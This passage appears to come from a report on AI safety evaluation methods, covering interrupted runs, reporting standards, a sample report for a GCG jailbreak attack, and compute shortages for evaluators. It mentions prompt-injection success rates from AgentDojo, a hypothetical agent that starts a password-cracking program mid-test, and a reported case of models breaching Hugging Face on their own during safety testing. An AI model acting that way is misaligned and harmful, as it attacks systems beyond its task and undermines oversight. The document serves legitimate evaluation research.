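The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that the interrupted runs would have gone on to behave like the others. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, state a similar condition for scoring an agent's predictions of its own success. If $T^*$ is the step at which a run's outcome would become certain, $C$ is the step at which an outside limit stops it and $X$ is the task, they require

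$$T^* \perp C \mid X$$

This means that, for a given task, the stopping time is unrelated to when the outcome would have become certain. A fixed budget of steps or compute meets this condition because it applies to every run regardless of how the run is going, but a monitor that stops a run because it looks likely to fail violates it. Raghu and colleagues also require that the stop itself give no further information about the outcome once the record up to that point is known.

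Some stops on a shared cluster are harder to classify. A node failure caused by a faulty power supply is unrelated to the agent's behaviour. But suppose both lost runs in the example crashed because the agent had started a password-cracking program that used up the node's memory. The agent's behaviour then caused the crashes, and treating those runs like the other six would understate the risk. If both would have ended in an unsafe act, the rate is 50%, not 33%. The team should therefore read the end of the log for every lost run before deciding how to treat the missing results.

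The same problem arises when a person stops an agent just before it does something harmful. The run contains no completed unsafe act, but the person stopped it because one seemed likely. The team should report these interventions as a separate category and give the rate both with and without them.

The condition also applies separately to each task. Long tasks are more likely to be preempted, and they may also offer more opportunities for harm. If a team combines long and short tasks in one Kaplan-Meier estimate, the runs that remain after others are preempted may come mostly from the shorter tasks. A separate estimate for each group of similar tasks reduces this bias, but each group then contains fewer runs.

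If a run stopped at a saved state, the team can continue it several times from there to estimate what would have happened. Raghu and colleagues define the true chance of success at any point as the share of such continuations that would succeed, and they use simulated continuations to check their scoring method. If the team continues each of the two lost runs five times and sees two unsafe acts in the ten continuations, each lost run counts as 0.2 of an unsafe act, and the overall estimate is 3.4/10 = 34%.

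Continuations take computing time, so Raghu and colleagues also offer a simpler score that assumes every interrupted run would have failed. This score no longer measures the chance of eventual success, and in their tests it could lead to a different conclusion from scoring only the completed runs. They describe the assumption as pessimistic, but in a test of dangerous abilities it can make a model look safer than it is.

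### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for how AI companies report tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. It has 28 criteria, and a report can earn full, half or no marks on each. Several of them apply to incomplete evaluations. The report must give the number of items the company tested the model on. For full marks, it must also give the number in the original test, explain how the company chose any subset, and state the maximum time or tokens allowed. The report should also give the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and the scores that would show a dangerous ability is present or absent, and say whether the company set those scores before the test.

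STREAM's checklist has no criterion for timeouts, unfinished runs or the reasons for missing results. A report on the 400-request example could give a rate of 15% with a 95% interval of 10.8% to 19.2% and satisfy the requirement for a measure of uncertainty. That interval covers only sampling error, and the missing 120 requests could take the true rate well outside it. The criterion on subsets would require the company to disclose that it ran 280 of 400 requests, but not whether it had planned to run only 280 or the evaluation stopped early.

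STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly run evaluation can still score well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three reports on leading models, all published in spring 2025, before STREAM came out. McCaslin and colleagues mention two other proposals that deal more directly with computing: "Audit Cards", which would record constraints such as the available hardware, and a checklist that includes computing budgets. They also cite CONSORT, the reporting guidelines for clinical trials, as a precedent. The guidelines call for reporting how many participants left each group and why, which is close to what a report on an incomplete safety evaluation needs.

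Some benchmarks already report their gaps clearly. *ReactionBench* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can rank moments in a video by how strongly a viewer reacts. If a model gives every moment the same score, the usual measure of agreement is undefined, and the benchmark counts the answer as zero. It leaves cases with no usable answer out of the average and counts them separately.

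In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) run eleven tests of how well language models imitate human survey answers. Their chart uses different symbols for tests that produced an estimate and tests they attempted but couldn't estimate. They don't combine the tests into a single score, because that would hide the failures. They also point out that a failed estimate can be informative. If a model never uses some of the possible answers, the statistical analysis may be impossible, and the missing answers are themselves a fault in the model's imitation of people.

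To check a report, readers need the individual results as well as the totals. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, examined 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a public collection built for UK AISI's Inspect software. They found enough saved evidence to recalculate a published result for only 14 of them. They marked the other 110 "STOP" and listed the first missing piece of evidence for each, along with the least that would be needed to continue. Often, the results needed for a comparison or the judge's decisions were missing.

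Qin and Tong state that a STOP is neither a zero score nor a failed benchmark. Their stops come from missing records rather than time limits, but the same rule suits an evaluation that ran out of time. Each unfinished item should have its own label, with the reason it is unfinished and what it would take to finish it. They also warn that a new run can't replace missing evidence from an old one.

Evaluators also have to report which attempts they counted when calculating the rate. Qin and Tong recalculated results from AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in an agent's data can take control of the agent. Under the published method, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. When they used a different rule for which attempts to count, the same attack outcomes gave rates of 32.0% and 19.7%, which reversed the order of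 the two models.

### A report for the 400-request example

Suppose the 400 requests were part of a GCG attack on two large models. The team shuffled the requests and ran them on the first model until its 160 node-hours were gone. The second model ran out of GPU memory in the pilot, so its attack never started. The team's report could look like this:

| Entry | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Planned and completed, model A | 400 planned, 300 started, 280 completed (70%) |
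| Planned and completed, model B | 400 planned, none started |
| Reasons for gaps, model A | 100 requests not started because the allocation ran out; 20 timed out, all of them requests with context |
| Reason for gap, model B | too little GPU memory to calculate gradients |
| Run order | random; order saved before the first job |
| Limits | 500 attack steps and one hour per request; 24 hours per job; 160 node-hours in total |
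| Hardware | one node with four 80 GB H100 GPUs; model at full precision |
| Scoring of timeouts | outcome unknown; counted as neither safe nor harmful |
| Retries | three requests resumed from saved progress after a node failure; no timed-out request repeated |
| Harmful answers, model A | 42 of 280 completed requests (15%) |
| Range with no assumptions | 10.5% to 40.5% of all 400 |
| Range using the random order | about 12% to 23% of all 400 |
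| Computing used | 640 GPU-hours, including loading, judging and repeated work |
| Computing needed to finish model A | at least 280 more GPU-hours |

The table gives coverage separately for each model because the combined figure, 280 of 800 or 35%, describes neither. The estimate for finishing model A assumes 24 minutes for an ordinary request and 48 for one with context, so the 100 unstarted requests need about 50 node-hours. The 20 timed-out requests need at least 20 more node-hours if the team has to rerun them from the beginning, and nobody knows how far beyond that they would run.

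A real report should also name the exact versions of the models, judge and software, and link to a file with one line per planned request. Each line should give the request's place in the run order, its status, its running time and, if it finished, the judge's decision. The file should include requests that never started, because readers need them to recalculate the coverage. If the models' answers are too dangerous to publish, the file can omit them, and readers can still check every figure in the table.

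The report should then list the claims that the evaluation's gaps rule out. The team can't claim that model A answers fewer than 20% of the 400 requests harmfully, because the range extends to about 23%. It also can't give a reliable rate for requests with context, because all 20 timeouts were on those requests and only about 55 of the 100 finished. Nor can it say whether model A is safer than model B, or whether either model would resist more than 500 steps of the attack. It can say that the attack obtained harmful answers to at least 42 of the 400 requests, as long as the judge was right about those 42, because the missing results can't lower that number.

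## Who runs short of compute and time, and what would help?

University researchers mostly run short of GPUs, while outside testers of unreleased models mostly run short of time. Free clusters and grants can ease the GPU shortage but do little for the shortage of time, because only the company that owns an unreleased model can give testers more days with it or a higher usage cap.

### Academic researchers

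*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 about which GPUs they could use for a single project. They could typically use four GPUs for days at a time, though some could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. The most common types were RTX 3090s (24 GB of memory), A6000s (48 GB) and A100s (80 GB). Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s, then the newest type.

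Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their cluster three out of five or lower. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer near deadlines. Few could rent GPUs instead, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years.

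The sample was small, and about 60% of respondents were PhD students. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, which may have attracted people with complaints. But Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found similar numbers in a larger survey, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers on large general-purpose models. Most projects used one to eight GPUs, and roughly half or more used four or fewer. Published figures can understate what a project needed. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the GPU count in the paper with the author's own answer, and 46% of the authors reported using more than the paper listed. Some of the extra GPUs may have gone to experiments that the authors left out.

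Four A100s provide 288 GPU-hours over three days. That is plenty for a static HarmBench test of a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes about ten GPU-hours, or for the earlier example of a GCG attack on an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes 72. The same attack on the 70-billion-parameter model needs 632 GPU-hours, more than twice what is available. Four RTX 3090s couldn't run that model uncompressed, because its weights take up 140 GB and the cards have 96 GB in total.

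Waiting longer doesn't help researchers whose machines have too little memory for a model. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents said their cluster couldn't run one job across several machines. Even a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, so these researchers can't load an uncompressed model with more than 320 billion parameters.

Universities are also falling further behind national laboratories and industry. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that computing capacity grows by about 18% a year at American universities, 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, universities would have 2.3 times their current capacity in five years, and industry would have 18 times its current capacity. The survey covers around 50 leading research universities, so it doesn't show how smaller colleges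 are doing.

### Outside testers of unreleased models

Some AI companies let outside organisations test a model before its release. In July 2026, some of these testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach their usage caps. Axios doesn't report how many testers it spoke to, so the article shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

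A shared token limit can greatly reduce the number of test attempts a team can complete. Suppose a team wants to give a model five attempts at each of ten hacking tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, or 2.5 billion tokens in all. The connection handles 500,000 tokens per minute, and four teams share it equally. The team can use 180 million tokens a day, so it needs about 14 days to finish. If it has access for only five days, it can complete 18 of its 50 attempts.

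The developer could solve this team's problem by allowing nine more days or by raising the cap. More GPUs or more money wouldn't help. All 50 attempts would cost about $500 at the average price UK AISI paid for attempts of this length.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because companies give access voluntarily. Testers "have to stay on their good side", he said, which leaves them poorly placed to demand better terms.

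Testers can also lack material for their tests. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a harder version of a hacking benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Buying information about ten flaws would cost at least a thousand times as much as the 50 attempts in the example.

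### Government institutes and developers

According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, academic groups, journalists and government AI safety institutes that independently test leading agents now run out of money before they hit technical obstacles. The article gives no budget for any institute. UK AISI uses budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so it can clearly afford runs that most universities can't.

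The same article puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million. A full PaperBench run, at about $9,500, is at most 0.02% of that. Running PaperBench three times on each of six models would cost an outside group more than $150,000. OpenAI, which built the benchmark, offers a version that skips running the agent's code, because many groups can't afford the full one. Developers can therefore pay for thorough testing far more easily than anyone else, although a planned release date may still leave them little time for it.

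### Is computing the main constraint?

The best evidence that computing isn't the main constraint on AI researchers comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed AI researchers in the United States between spring and July 2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. When asked what they would spend more on first if their project's budget doubled, 52% chose hiring and about a fifth chose computing. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of computing, and 43% had never rejected one because of computing. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as industry researchers, though industry's GPUs may have been faster.

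In the same survey, however, 76% of respondents said they had at least sometimes revised a project over the previous two years because they lacked compute. The heaviest users, especially those at universities, worried most about future access.

Gelles and colleagues report no separate result for evaluation, and they ran the survey before ChatGPT came out and before long agent tests were common. A team that runs optimised attacks on large models probably resembles the survey's heavy users more than its average respondent. People also tend to choose projects that their available compute allows, and one respondent described doing so deliberately. The survey therefore can't measure how many studies were never proposed for lack of compute.

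Still, the result is a reason not to rely on GPUs alone. EquiStamp's problem is a lack of data, and someone has to write and check the software that lets a long agent test resume after a job ends.

### Free clusters and national machines

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, runs a cluster of 256 A100s that is free for research on machine learning safety. The cluster has a support team for users, which also addresses part of the staffing problem. It supported the research by Zou and colleagues that introduced GCG.

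The terms suit safety evaluations well. CAIS sets no limit on GPU-hours for approved projects, so one could run the 632 GPU-hour attack. Jobs may run for up to 48 hours, or longer with staff approval. Access lasts for one or two periods of about four months, and researchers can then apply for an extension. But the scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs, and CAIS warns that booking GPUs may be impossible in the weeks before a major conference deadline.

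Getting access is the bigger obstacle. CAIS is not taking general applications and accepts new outside users only if they already have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

National machines are much larger, but safety evaluation has to compete with other work for time on them. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offered British researchers and companies between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, to use within six or 12 months. Its listed priority areas are scientific, such as nuclear fusion and medical research, and do not include safety evaluation. The call had closed by late September 2026, according to the government's *AI open access call*. A smaller scheme, Gateway, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours within three months and explicitly allows benchmarking, according to Startup Networks.

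| Offer | GPU-hours | GCG attacks on 400 requests, 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster for safety research (CAIS) | no fixed limit | no fixed limit |
| Gateway, UK (Startup Networks) | up to 10,000 | 15 |
| Large call, UK (UKRI) | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 79 to 2,215 |

Even the smallest of these would be enough for most of the tests that academics struggle to run, but places are hard to win. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that over 200 start-ups applied for time on the British machines within three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours in total, or an average of roughly 335,000 each.

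In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. An older programme, ACCESS, gives researchers time on national machines, approving small requests quickly and reviewing large ones competitively. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that universities in the top category for research activity used about three-quarters of the computing time on these national resources between 2014 and 2023. Free computing therefore went mostly to institutions that were already well equipped, perhaps because they have more staff to write applications.

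Both American programmes are changing. Current funding for ACCESS is due to end in 2027, and in September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent AI resource. Allen and Taufer say the centre is still working out how that resource will operate, so this would be a good time to ask for a share for safety evaluations.

### Longer and reserved slots

A longer job limit helps only with work that a team can't split or interrupt, such as a 30-hour agent attempt with open connections. A reserved block of GPUs does more for a team with a deadline, because it removes the wait in the queue. Harvard University's Kempner Institute offers Harvard faculty up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days, or 46,080 GPU-hours. With all 64, the large GCG attack would take about ten hours instead of 158. But if the team's software fails on the first day, the reserved GPUs may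 sit idle while other users wait. Running its pilot before the reservation starts would help the team avoid this.

### Grants and credits

Schmidt Sciences' 2026 programme for trustworthy AI offered grants of up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones. *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* (Griffin, 2026) reports that applicants could also ask for computing resources. The AI Safety Fund has given more than $5 million to a group of 11 grantees. The fund had invited proposals on topics including agent evaluation, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI models.

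Developers can also pay for researchers' computing directly. The research-funding website Granted reports that Anthropic's safety fellowship includes roughly $60,000 of computing per fellow over four months. At UK AISI's average price, that would buy about 6,000 hacking attempts of 50 million tokens each, but it would cover only six full PaperBench runs. The money is for fellows, so it is no substitute for credits that an independent tester could use to check the company's models. A tester who relies on a developer for credits as well as access has one more reason to avoid displeasing it.

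### Earlier access

Some evaluators want to start testing models during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that harm can now begin before release, because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests. Axios cites a breach of the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI's models carried out on their own during safety testing.

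Starting evaluations during training would give testers more time, but they would also have more to test, because the model keeps changing and a result from March may not hold in May. The research group EleutherAI saved 154 versions of each of its 16 Pythia models, or 2,464 in all, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a warning that evaluating so many versions could cost more than the training itself. A practical compromise is to run a small set of tests on a few versions during training and keep the full evaluation for the final one. The early rounds would also let testers find faults in their own software before the final evaluation, when time is short.

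### Sharing results

Teams often spend compute and time on runs that someone else has already done. A developer may run a set of agent tests, an academic group may repeat some of them, and an auditor and a journalist may each run them again. They usually can't reuse the earlier work because the developer published only a total score and left out the individual results, the scaffold or the prompts.

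The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, tries to fix this with its project Every Eval Ever. The project provides a common format for results, software that checks whether a file follows it, and converters for the logs of several popular harnesses, including Inspect. Dozens of contributors have added results to its public collection.

Item-level results would also make possible some of the cuts described earlier. Ndzomga's method for choosing agent tasks, for example, depends on full results from earlier agents, which few teams could produce themselves. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening tests combined, but gives no calculation. The claim is more plausible for agent tests, where shortening has cut computing two- to 3.5-fold, than for static tests, where it has cut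 computing a hundredfold.

Sharing results can't help with the first test of an unreleased model, because nobody else has results for it. Evaluators also have to rerun adaptive attacks on each new model. And they may have to withhold the model's most dangerous answers, which are often the ones another team would most like to check.

### Testing early or waiting

Delaying tests would save a team money, because running a model at a given level of ability soon becomes cheaper, but it is risky. Cottier (2025) explains in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that as the price falls, many more people can afford to use a new ability, including those who want to do harm with it. He estimates that thorough and timely testing of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. The price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year,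 depending on the benchmark and score. At these rates, a test that costs $1 million today would cost between about $1,100 and $111,000 after one year.

Falling prices also shorten the time that a low-budget test remains informative. At these rates, the cost of a 50-million-token attempt would fall to today's cost of a 2.5-million-token attempt within about five to 16 months, rather than the four years in the earlier example.

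Cottier says it is unclear whether prices will keep falling this fast, and his range is too wide for precise planning. Prices are also falling partly because newer models reach the same score more cheaply, so a team that waits may end up testing a different model, with different safety training. But his argument doesn't require every team to run every expensive test at once. Soon after a model appears, a few attempts with a very large budget can show whether it has a dangerous ability at all. Later, when each attempt costs less, the team can measure how reliably models show that ability.
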